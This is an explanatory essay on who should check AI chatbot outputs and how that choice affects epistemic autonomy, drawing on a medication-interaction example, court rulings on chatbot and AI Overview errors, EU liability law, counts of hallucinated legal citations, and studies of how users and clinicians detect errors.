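# Who should verify AI outputs: users or developers, and what the choice does to epistemic autonomy

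## What does it mean to check an AI output, and what is epistemic autonomy?

Chatbots and similar tools run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. People ask them about medicine, law, history and almost anything else. Some of the answers are wrong, and the wrong ones tend to read as well as the right ones, so somebody has to check them. Verification, or checking, means finding out whether a particular output is correct and supported. The company that trained the model, an organisation that uses it in its own service, the person who asked, or an outside body can do this. The choice of who checks affects how many errors get through. It also affects how far people continue to form beliefs by their own judgement, which philosophers call epistemic autonomy ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief).

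Suppose a woman on warfarin, a blood thinner, wakes with a headache and asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen. The chatbot says an occasional normal dose is fine, but taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

Similar mistakes have already hurt people. In November 2026 France's medicines agency, the ANSM, warned the public about AI advice on medicines. *L'ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l'IA pour doser les médicaments* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the agency had counted eight cases of adverse effects in patients who followed such advice, one of whom went to hospital. The cases go back to 2024 and include paracetamol overdoses, and the true number could be much higher, according to *L'ANSM lance une alerte après plusieurs erreurs médicales liées à l'IA* (Jonniaux, 2026). Eight reports are weak evidence of how often this happens, since a case counts only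 if somebody connects the harm to the chatbot and tells the agency. The agency asked patients to check every chatbot answer against the leaflet or with a health professional, which puts the work on the user, although other people could do it too.

### Who could check one answer

- The developer, meaning the company or group that trains a model and decides how to release it, can test the model before release. It would put thousands of questions about pairs of medicines to the model, compare the answers with a trusted reference, and retrain the model or block the topic if the results were bad. Only by luck would the test include this woman's question, with her dose and her medical history.
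- The developer can also check at the moment of answering, by running a second process on the draft before she sees it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple version on four leading models. The model produced two answers, the same model judged whether they agreed, and it gave no answer if they did not. Wrong answers fell, but so did right ones.
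- The deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use in its own service or work. Here it might be a pharmacy chain with a chat window on its website. It could limit the chatbot to a drug database that it maintains, have a pharmacist read a sample of the conversations, or send every question about interactions to a member of staff.
- The user can read the leaflets, or open whatever links came with the answer. She would need to know that ibuprofen belongs to a class of drugs called NSAIDs, because the warfarin leaflet may name only the class.
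- Her doctor or pharmacist can compare the answer with her record and with a professional database, provided that she mentions it to them at all. There is some reason to ask them: specialist pharmacists gave more accurate and more complete answers to medicines questions than Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini did, in research that Paola (2026) describes in *AI chatbots 'insufficient' source for meds info*, although most of the chatbots' answers carried a low risk of harm.
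- An outside evaluator, a body independent of the developer, can put its own questions to the system and publish what it finds. University researchers in Wisconsin did this with OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool, and found a dangerously high dose and misread research among its answers, according to the UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). Such a finding can warn later users. It comes too late for anyone who has already taken the dose.

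None of these checkers has everything the job requires. The developer can examine the model but does not have the woman's medical record, while her doctor has the record but cannot examine the model. Verification capacity here means skill, time, access, tools and money, and the five parties have very different amounts of each. Even a hospital team can lack the access it needs. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's model on the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in September 2025. They could not confirm that OpenAI had left the model unchanged during the two weeks of testing, and their results appeared a year later.

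### Four things that people call verification

Someone who has "verified" the answer about ibuprofen may have done any of several different things.

The plainest way to check an AI output is to find out whether its claim is true. This requires a standard to compare the claim with, and the standard may be incomplete. Ceylan's team asked ChatGPT-5 to report only major or forbidden drug combinations, and it produced 726 alerts. For 349 of them, nearly half, the UpToDate Drug Interaction Checker, a rule-based tool that hospitals subscribe to, listed no interaction. Some of those alerts may still be correct, because a rule-based tool can miss combinations outside its database. Ceylan and colleagues therefore treat UpToDate as a comparator and not as the final truth. Someone would have to investigate each disputed pair to find out which alerts were correct.

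Checking can also mean opening the cited source to see whether it supports the claim. Suppose the chatbot correctly advises against ibuprofen but links to a page about paracetamol, which doesn't support the advice. A false answer can also match its source if the page is outdated. Some systems give users no source to check. In a test of Thai drug questions, *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot cited websites while ChatGPT and Gemini gave no citations. Copilot's sources ranged from Britain's National Health Service to Pantip, a Thai discussion forum. Matching a forum post may not make an answer any more likely to be true.

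A user can also check the reasoning behind an output. "Avoid ibuprofen with warfarin, because both are painkillers" is good advice with a bad argument, since warfarin is not a painkiller, and she may apply the same argument to the next pill. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should supply an audit trail that gives the evidence for a conclusion, the criteria for choosing that evidence, and the conditions under which the conclusion would fail. This differs from tracing a claim to a source, which is what most current tests of attribution measure. The paper also warns that the reasoning today's models print can be a plausible account added to an output that was already fixed, so checking the printed steps may not test the process that produced the answer.

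Last, people say they have verified a system when they have measured how often it is right. Much of what developers and outside evaluators measure is this kind of reliability, because they can measure it in bulk. But it is a property of the system, not of any one answer, and the woman with the headache needs to know whether one particular claim is right.

### What "right 95% of the time" leaves open

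Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about pairs of medicines and gets 950 of them right. The woman has one of these answers, and she can't tell from its wording whether it is right. A pharmacist who checked 100 of the answers at random would find about five errors and miss about 45. Someone would have to check all 1,000 to be sure of finding every error. If the woman asks ten such questions in a year, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one answer is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

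The average also doesn't show which mistakes the system makes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pairs are dangerous. A chatbot that labels 50 of them safe and makes no other mistakes scores 95%, but it misses half the dangerous pairs, and one in 19 of its "safe" answers is wrong. A chatbot that flags every dangerous pair but also wrongly flags 50 safe ones scores 95% too, and all its "safe" answers are right.

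Real figures can fall in this range. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports a mean accuracy of 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini on patients' questions about 20 cancer drugs. The median was 100% for both, so at least half of each chatbot's answers had no scored error.

Users of many machines get some sign when a result is bad. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who can see that a patient has breathed during an MRI scan and knows that the image will suffer. AI systems mostly lack such signals, so their users have to rely on general claims about reliability and have little guidance on when to accept or question an output.

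How much this matters depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues use a rule for scoring tests that also works for deciding whether to act on an answer. Suppose acting on a right answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses *L*, and not acting gains or loses nothing. Acting is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). If that chance is 95%, *L* must be below 19. Ibuprofen would spare the woman a few hours of headache, and a serious bleed is far more than 19 times as bad, so she should check. If she had asked what an acronym stood for, she could probably skip the check.

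### Why the errors are fluent

A language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what plausibly comes next, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use* contrasts with retrieving verified facts. Models rarely get grammar and spelling wrong because these follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Each was a hallucination, a false or invented output presented as fact. They also proved, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if that text contains no errors.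 Later training reduces the problem, but most of the popular tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure.

Researchers disagree about whether developers could eliminate hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of them on all inputs. Kalai's group regards them as a product of training and scoring rather than an inherent defect. The two positions seem compatible if "I don't know" counts as an acceptable answer, because a model that cannot be right about everything need not answer everything. On medicines, language models appear to do well on common drug interactions but fail on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training, as *Deep learning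 and generative AI for medical imaging* notes. Patients are also unlikely to have heard the right answers to those questions from anyone else.

### Autonomy, dependence and three conditions

Autonomy means self-government. Buijsman and colleagues divide it into competence, the mental capacities a person needs to make informed decisions, and authenticity, which requires that the values behind those decisions be the person's own. Epistemic autonomy is self-government in matters of belief. It means judging reasons and sources for oneself, including deciding whom to trust. Epistemic dependence means believing something on someone else's word because one cannot assess the evidence oneself.

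Even before she used a chatbot, the woman believed the warfarin leaflet without having seen the trials behind it, and she probably could not have judged them if she had. Marchal and colleagues, following the philosopher John Hardwig, observe that nobody has the time or the means to master every subject, so everyone relies on the word of others. Autonomy therefore cannot simply mean not depending on others, or nobody would have any. If she chooses her pharmacist on good grounds and then takes his word, she has used her judgement about whom to trust, though philosophers disagree about whether such deference still reduces her autonomy. The philosopher Catherine Elgin takes a demanding view, which Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) adopt in *Althea*, their work on an AI fact-checking system. On this view, a responsible judgement has to be the person's own doing, so a system that hands her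 a verified conclusion, however accurate, replaces her judgement instead of supporting it.

Much of the disagreement about who should check AI outputs becomes clearer once one separates three conditions that the woman might be in.

She might check for herself. She reads both leaflets, finds the warning about NSAIDs and leaves the ibuprofen in the drawer.

The patient might be able to check the answer but choose not to. The answer came with a link to the leaflet, she can read the leaflet's language, and she has ten minutes to spare. Being able to check has some value even if she never does. As long as a few other patients open their links, someone can notice when the links don't support the answers.

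Or someone accountable might check for her. A pharmacist, for example, looks at her record, explains the advice if she asks, and can lose their licence for carelessness. She still depends on someone else's word, but she has grounds for relying on it and recourse if it proves wrong.

Any of these can be present without the others. A developer may test its model thoroughly but accept no responsibility for a bad answer. A doctor who signs an AI-written note without reading it is answerable for a note that nobody has checked. The ANSM's advice to read the leaflet assumes that patients are able to check. A patient with poor eyesight and nine prescriptions may not be, and then only the ANSM's other advice, to ask a professional, would help her.

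Several parties can usually share the checking. The developer can measure how often its model goes wrong on pairs of medicines, the pharmacy chain can pass hard questions to its staff, and the woman can compare the dose with the one on the box and leave the interaction to the pharmacist. How to divide the work is harder to say. It depends largely on facts, such as whom laws and terms of service now hold responsible, whether users catch errors when they look for them, and whether they keep that skill if they mostly rely on AI. Developers can run checks that nobody else can, which may also give them power over what others come to believe. Liability might shift the checking to those who do it best, or it might only change who gets blamed. Software could perhaps do part of the checking. Philosophers ask what a person gives up by relying on someone else's checks. Two practical questions are whether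 it helps users if anyone can download the model and run it, and which institutions could give people the means to check if they cannot do enough alone.

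## Who is held responsible for checking AI outputs today?

Developers' terms of use make customers responsible for checking outputs. OpenAI's *business terms*, which apply to companies that use its models in their own work, make the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether an output is accurate. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks terms of use, OpenAI's consumer terms of March 2026, still in place that July, require individual users to evaluate an output for accuracy "before using or sharing" it. Google asks users of NotebookLM, its tool for working with documents, to "carefully evaluate all output" and not to rely on it for medical or legal matters, in a clause that ConductAtlas also quotes. Microsoft's October 2025 terms went further and described the Copilot chatbot as "for entertainment purposes only", according to TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not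 to Rely on AI Outputs*.

Under its text box, ChatGPT has long shown a short warning that it can make mistakes and that people should check important information.

Taken literally, the consumer terms require the woman on warfarin to establish whether ibuprofen is safe for her before she acts on the chatbot's answer, even though that is the question she asked it. OpenAI does not learn whether she does. The clause matters mainly if she is harmed and complains, because the company can then reply that she agreed to check. If she used the pharmacy chain's chat window instead, the chain would be OpenAI's customer and would have taken on responsibility for evaluating the answers. It could then try to pass that responsibility on to her through its own terms.

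The duty to check whether an output is correct before anyone relies on it is easy to confuse with the duty to pay for the loss if it was wrong. A pharmacist can have both duties, but the law sometimes imposes only one. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes, however carefully it tested the product. A lawyer who files an invented precedent can face discipline even if the other side spots it at once and nobody loses any money.

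Terms of use are meant to make users responsible both for checking outputs and for the loss if they don't. But the terms bind only the people who accept them. Someone a chatbot falsely describes as a fraudster may never have used it, and people in that position brought several of the leading court cases.

### Two courts on the argument that users can check

Mark Walters hosts radio programmes about gun rights in the United States. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation both men had ties to, and the summary falsely said Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious because he knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things and that the version he was using had a data cutoff earlier than the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was a hallucination.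 Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation, and on 19 May 2025 the Georgia Superior Court ruled against him on three grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains them with extracts from the opinion.

The court first found that ChatGPT's output was not defamatory. A reasonable user in Riehl's position, who had seen ChatGPT make things up before and had received repeated warnings, would not have taken the output as fact "without attempting to verify it", and Riehl himself had not believed it.

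Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. He produced no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a model known to hallucinate, but the court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error however careful it was, which is strict liability rather than negligence. The court also classed Walters as a public figure, so under American law he had to meet the harder test of actual malice, which requires showing that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to prevent such errors and warn users were industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut him.

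The remaining ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. Georgia law also barred him from claiming punitive damages because he had never requested a retraction.

The warnings helped OpenAI both on how a reader would understand the output and on whether the company had been careful. The commentary on Eric Goldman's blog treats the case as too weak to teach much, but adds that if warnings alone are enough to defeat a defamation claim, this kind of lawsuit has no future. The court did not have to go that far, because its first ground also depended on what Riehl knew and on his disbelief. OpenAI therefore benefited from a check that somebody else had done. The court would have faced a harder question if Riehl had been a sponsor who believed the accusation and dropped Walters's programme.

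The argument went differently in Munich. In January 2026, when someone typed the name of a local publishing house into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Anyone who accepted the suggestion could get an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above its search results. The summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and subscription traps. Google's system had confused the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with other companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning, was about neither of them. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

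On 28 May the Munich Regional Court ruled for the publishers on most points (LG München I, 2026). Under German law, a search engine that only lists other people's pages does not have to act until someone notifies it of an obvious violation. But the court held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, because Google's system had answered the question in its own words, organised the material under its own headings, added advice on what victims should do, and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the system and its algorithms, and Google could check the result, at least by comparing it with the pages it drew on. Earlier courts had spared search engines a general duty to check because nobody could find their way around the internet without them. The Munich court observed that people can manage without AI Overviews, since the ordinary results are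 still there.

Google argued that sensible users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but did not think it helped Google's case, because a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it by further research. German press law already takes account of people who read only the front page, so a publisher is liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, whatever the article inside adds. The overview also made sense by itself and did not indicate that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everybody had to open every link. In this case, opening the links would have shown a careful reader that the cited warning concerned other companies. This method is less dependable in general,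 because the linked pages often fail to support even correct answers, according to an accuracy study of AI Overviews.

LG München I did not require Google to check every overview before anyone sees it. The judges thought the duty to check might reasonably begin only when somebody points out a possible violation, but they left the question open because the publishers had complained twice. They refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. They reasoned that such a limit would have left the publishers with nobody to turn to, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims and Google could have ignored any falsehood that took some work to recognise.

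The court issued an injunction barring Google from repeating the listed claims in such overviews. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000, payable to the state, or detention of Google's managers if the fine cannot be collected. The publishers received no damages because they had only asked the court to stop the statements, which a German court can order without finding fault. Google must also pay 80% of the court costs. It can hardly comply with the injunction without doing some checking, although the order does not quite impose a duty to check.

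In its first reaction, Google told The Decoder that "people can dig deeper and verify", repeating the argument that had just failed in court (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). On 12 June it announced an appeal (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the way AI Overviews work, in a statement quoted in MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*. The ruling is not final, and a higher court could still restore the search-engine protection.

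Differences in the facts explain much of the apparent conflict between the two decisions. In both cases the injured party was an outsider who had no chance to check the output before others saw it. But only one person is known to have read ChatGPT's accusation against Walters, and he had read the warnings and didn't believe it. Google's overviews in the Munich case appeared at the top of a results page, with further explanation behind a menu symbol, and could reach anyone who looked up the publishers, including their customers. The Munich judges asked how a reasonable public would understand the text and didn't require proof that it had deceived a particular reader. Walters also wanted money, for which he had to prove fault, while the publishers wanted the statements stopped, for which they did not.

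### Other courts, other theories

Besides the Munich case, Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* lists three German rulings, each based on a different branch of law. In September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court accepted in principle that Google could be liable under competition law for a false overview. The doctors' association that had sued over a medical overview still lost, because the judges did not find the text wrong when read as a whole. Later that month the Hamburg Regional Court applied personality rights, the German protection against false and damaging statements, to a claim that xAI's chatbot Grok had invented about the campaign group Campact. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

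Vetrugno sees a convergence in these decisions. The results are similar, but "convergence" may be a little strong, because the four courts used three legal theories and one claimant lost on the facts. The law firm SKW Schwarz compared the Munich decision with a second one and found that the courts started from the same premise but took different approaches. On that premise, the protections for neutral intermediaries are weaker or no longer apply once a court treats an output as the provider's own statement. The Hamm appeal gives the Federal Court of Justice a chance to decide whether the premise is right.

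A Chinese court has chosen a rule closer to Georgia's. In a case made public in January 2026, a man asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about its campus. When he objected, the chatbot's reply said the information was correct and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was not. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. It held that a chatbot's promises do not bind its developer, and that a text-generating service of this kind is not a product, so the man had to prove the developer was at fault. The developer had displayed warnings and used common techniques to improve accuracy, and the man had not shown that the false answer caused him any loss.

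But the Hangzhou judges described duties that vary with the danger, and a general warning does not satisfy all of them. A developer must screen strictly for content that the law prohibits. For ordinary mistakes, it must state the system's limits prominently and take the precautions usual in the industry. When an answer touches on something as serious as a person's safety, the developer must give a specific warning at that point. By this standard, the chatbot that told a warfarin patient to go ahead with ibuprofen might well fall short if the only warning was a permanent notice at the bottom of the screen.

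*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an older case, is usually cited when an organisation uses a chatbot to deal with its own customers. In 2022 Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could apply for the airline's bereavement discount after travelling. The answer linked to a page that stated the opposite rule. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested, among other things, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and found the airline negligent. It saw no reason for a customer to double-check one part of a company's website against another. Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

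The sum was small and the tribunal handles minor claims, so the decision binds nobody else. But it dealt with a situation that didn't arise in the Georgia or Munich cases: the user believed the output, acted on it and lost money, although he had a link to the correct rule in front of him. The tribunal still put the loss on the deployer, which was easy to do because Air Canada knew its own refund policy. A pharmacy chain that gives advice on drug interactions has a harder job checking its answers, because the right answer depends on the patient.

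### Professionals keep the duty

Courts apply nearly the reverse of the Munich reasoning to people who use AI in their work for others. A lawyer cannot excuse an error in AI output to a judge by blaming the developer, however convincing the output looked.

The Nebraska Supreme Court gave the clearest statement of a lawyer's responsibility for citations in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case decided in March 2026. The judges found 20 faulty citations in a brief filed by the husband's lawyer, who denied using AI. The court did not need to decide whether to believe him, because it held that existing professional rules cover fictitious authority "whether through generative AI or not". Those rules require a lawyer to be honest with the court, competent, diligent, and able to show a real legal basis for each argument. A US state has since amended its court rules to explicitly require filings to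 include verification that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

A lawyer who only checked that each authority in the Nebraska brief existed would have missed most of the problems. The judges labelled only four of the brief's 20 citations as fictitious cases. Most of the others named a real case, statute or court rule but attached an invented quotation or a holding that the source did not contain.

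This duty differs from the one in OpenAI's terms because other people enforce it. The wife's lawyer had a strong reason to look for mistakes and gave the court a chart of them. The judges did their own review and referred the husband's lawyer to the state official who handles lawyer discipline. The court also struck out the brief and dismissed the appeal, so the husband lost his chance to contest the reduction of his time with his child. He bore much of the loss even though the duty to check was his lawyer's, unless he can recover something by suing for malpractice.

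Penalties vary widely and seem to depend as much on the lawyer's honesty as on the original mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* notes that the judge punished them partly because they stood by the invented cases after others had questioned them. The lawyers had turned to ChatGPT because their limited research subscription did not give them the federal cases they wanted, so they also had no easy way to check its answers. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes her offence as dishonesty about four hallucinated cases, neglect of clients and other violations, so it is hard to tell what penalty she would have received for the four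 cases alone.

### What the counts of fake citations can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 17 May 2026 it held 1,455. On 10 October it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. The list grew by about five entries a day both before and after May, compared with fewer than two a day in 2025. The comparison is rough because Charlotin can add an old decision whenever he learns of it.

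Most of the people involved were representing themselves, often because they could not get a lawyer, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. They have no professional licence to lose, and judges treat them unevenly. An appeal court in Western Australia dismissed one man's appeal and remarked that his authorities were fictitious, but imposed no penalty. In Maine, a court dismissed a self-represented claimant's complaint and ordered the claimant to pay the other side's legal fees.

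The list shows that the problem is widespread and records how judges respond to it. The share of AI-assisted filings that contain made-up material is unknown, because nobody counts the filings that AI helped to write. The list also omits made-up material that neither the opponent nor the judge noticed. A rise in the number of listed cases may mean that more people are filing unchecked output, or that more judges are looking for it.

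The numbers also depend on what the compiler counts. In Britain the barrister Matthew Lee listed 76 cases on 3 September 2026, in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, and reached 100 by 28 October, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. He includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed published judgments from England and Wales for 2026 alone and found at least 25 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Its total includes cases that a list of fake citations would leave out, such as one in which a police officer had used Copilot to write a victim's statement and told it to make the statement as tear-jerking as possible.

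Sometimes nobody can establish whether AI was involved. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two non-existent cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked the citations properly and could not explain their origin, but denied that generative AI had written that part. The judges made no finding about where the citations came from. They removed them and the arguments attached to them, referred her for possible discipline, and repeated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the company Axis Intelligence still listed the case in its tracker as one of 48 documented AI incidents, although its own rules exclude judgments that leave the origin open. The entry accurately recorded the lawyer's denial and linked to a real source, but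 that source did not support the classification, which is the same kind of failure as an unsupported chatbot answer.

The uncertainty didn't change the lawyer's duty, but it matters to anyone who wants to use such lists as evidence about AI. The true number of AI fabrications in court could be higher or lower than the lists suggest.

### The European rules

EU law covers compensation for damage and the checking of AI outputs in separate statutes. The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. Judges can order the company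 to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, they can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The company cannot exclude this liability by contract, so a clause that makes the user solely responsible does not block such a claim.

The user's own conduct can still affect liability. A court considers warnings and instructions when deciding whether a product was defective, and it may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. Judges will have to decide case by case whether believing a chatbot without checking is a fault.

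The directive also compensates individuals only for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover harm to reputation or purely financial loss, so none of the claimants in the chatbot cases described above could have used it. The woman on warfarin would have a covered loss if the ibuprofen caused a bleed, but the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view of the previous directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured herself. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's answer may be different because the software that produces it is a product, but no court has settled this yet.

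A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose claims depend on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. It would have let judges order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims therefore remain under each member state's national law, which is why the Munich judges applied the German Civil Code.

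The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, calls the duty to check "human oversight" and applies it to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or work as safety components in medical devices. The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems, the Act does not require anyone to check each output. It comes closest to doing so for remote biometric identification, which matches faces or other features against a database. In most cases, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

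These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. A company that neglects these duties will risk a fine, but the person harmed by the unchecked output will not receive the money. The Munich court counted Google as a provider under the Act, but found that the Act gave the publishers no basis for their claim, only a right to complain to a supervisory authority.

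Even after 2028, the oversight rules will not cover most everyday answers. A general chatbot that answers a question about painkillers is not normally a high-risk system unless its developer intends it for medical use. If the patient asking about ibuprofen sees an instruction to check the answer, it will most likely still be the one in the terms of use.

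## How well do users check AI outputs, and do they keep the skill?

How much work it takes to check an answer depends on how often answers are wrong and whether the linked sources help readers spot the errors. The best-known figures on both come from a test that the startup Oumi ran for The New York Times on Google's AI Overviews, the search summaries at issue in the Munich case. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) explains how Oumi ran the test.

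Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions and answers that OpenAI compiled for testing models. A program typed the questions into Google, captured each AI overview and copied the passages it linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview's answer with SimpleQA's, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the linked passages supported each claim. In early 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 was writing the overviews, Oumi could assess 1,609 of them. About 9% gave the wrong answer, 52% gave the right answer but included at least one claim that the linked passages didn't support, and 39% were right and fully supported.

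Press accounts give a slightly different figure. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* puts the unsupported share at 56% of correct answers, up from 37% under the older Gemini 2. Applied to 91 correct answers, 56% gives about 51 right but unsupported and 40 right and supported, which hardly changes the result. The rise is less certain because, according to Webb, it rests on only 158 questions tested in both rounds, and both percentages are shares of all the overviews, including the wrong ones. Accuracy on those questions rose from 89% to 94%, so the overviews may have become both more accurate and harder to check.

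An overview could be right and still count as unsupported, because GPT-5 judged only the answer to the question while HallOumi++ judged every claim. An overview with the correct year of birth and an unsourced detail about the person's school would be among the 52. Oumi also used only the passages that Google's links pointed to, and a reader who read the whole page might find more support. Google objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble real searches and contains some wrong answers.

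Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used searches closer to what people type. In March and April 2026 they ran 55,393 trending queries, about half of them on sport, and collected 7,583 overviews. They split these into 98,020 claims and checked each against the full text of the cited pages. About 4% of claims conflicted with a source and 7% did not appear in any, so 11% were unsupported, compared with 33% in Oumi's study. The gap probably reflects Oumi's harder questions and narrower view of the sources, and Xu and colleagues also accepted loosely worded support. The overviews averaged 13 claims each, so if unsupported claims fell at random, 78% of overviews would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower because unsupported claims are likely to cluster.

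If a reader opens an overview's links and finds no support for a claim, the reader should be more suspicious of the overview's answer, but it is still probably right. By Oumi's counts, which give a rough estimate, 33 of every 100 claims had no support, and 4 of those 33 came from overviews that answered the question wrongly. That is about 12%, compared with about 6% for supported claims. Checking the links is also slow, since the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected cited a median of eight pages.

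A link that supports the claim may still lead to a bad source. Justin Elliott, an investigative reporter at ProPublica, was finishing a story when a Google AI answer made him think he had missed something major. Elliott (2026) explains in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* that the answer was tied to a real company's fictional website. Online listings presented the company as a multinational oil storage business, but its phone numbers also belonged to a Houston baklava caterer, a Dallas-area taxi service and an obstetrician's office. Someone who only compared the AI answer with the website would probably have accepted it.

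Few people click the links in AI summaries. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside an AI summary on about 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. People who click less may be looking for less information, but Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users any more satisfied. Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, since a person can also check an answer against memory or ask somebody.

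### Do experts notice the errors?

The low click rate would matter less if readers could spot mistakes using what they already know. Doctors ought to be good at this with medical text.

In September 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a test of junior clinicians who read medical information written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in simulated encounters with patients. The clinicians caught 15.8% of the hallucinations, according to *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), and about 13% of them caught none. The clinicians were no better at catching the more dangerous mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people save their attention for the cases that matter.

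More training may not be enough to fix this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group got suggestions without errors, while the other got suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes. Ashoo reports scores of 90% with the sound advice and 76% with the faulty advice.

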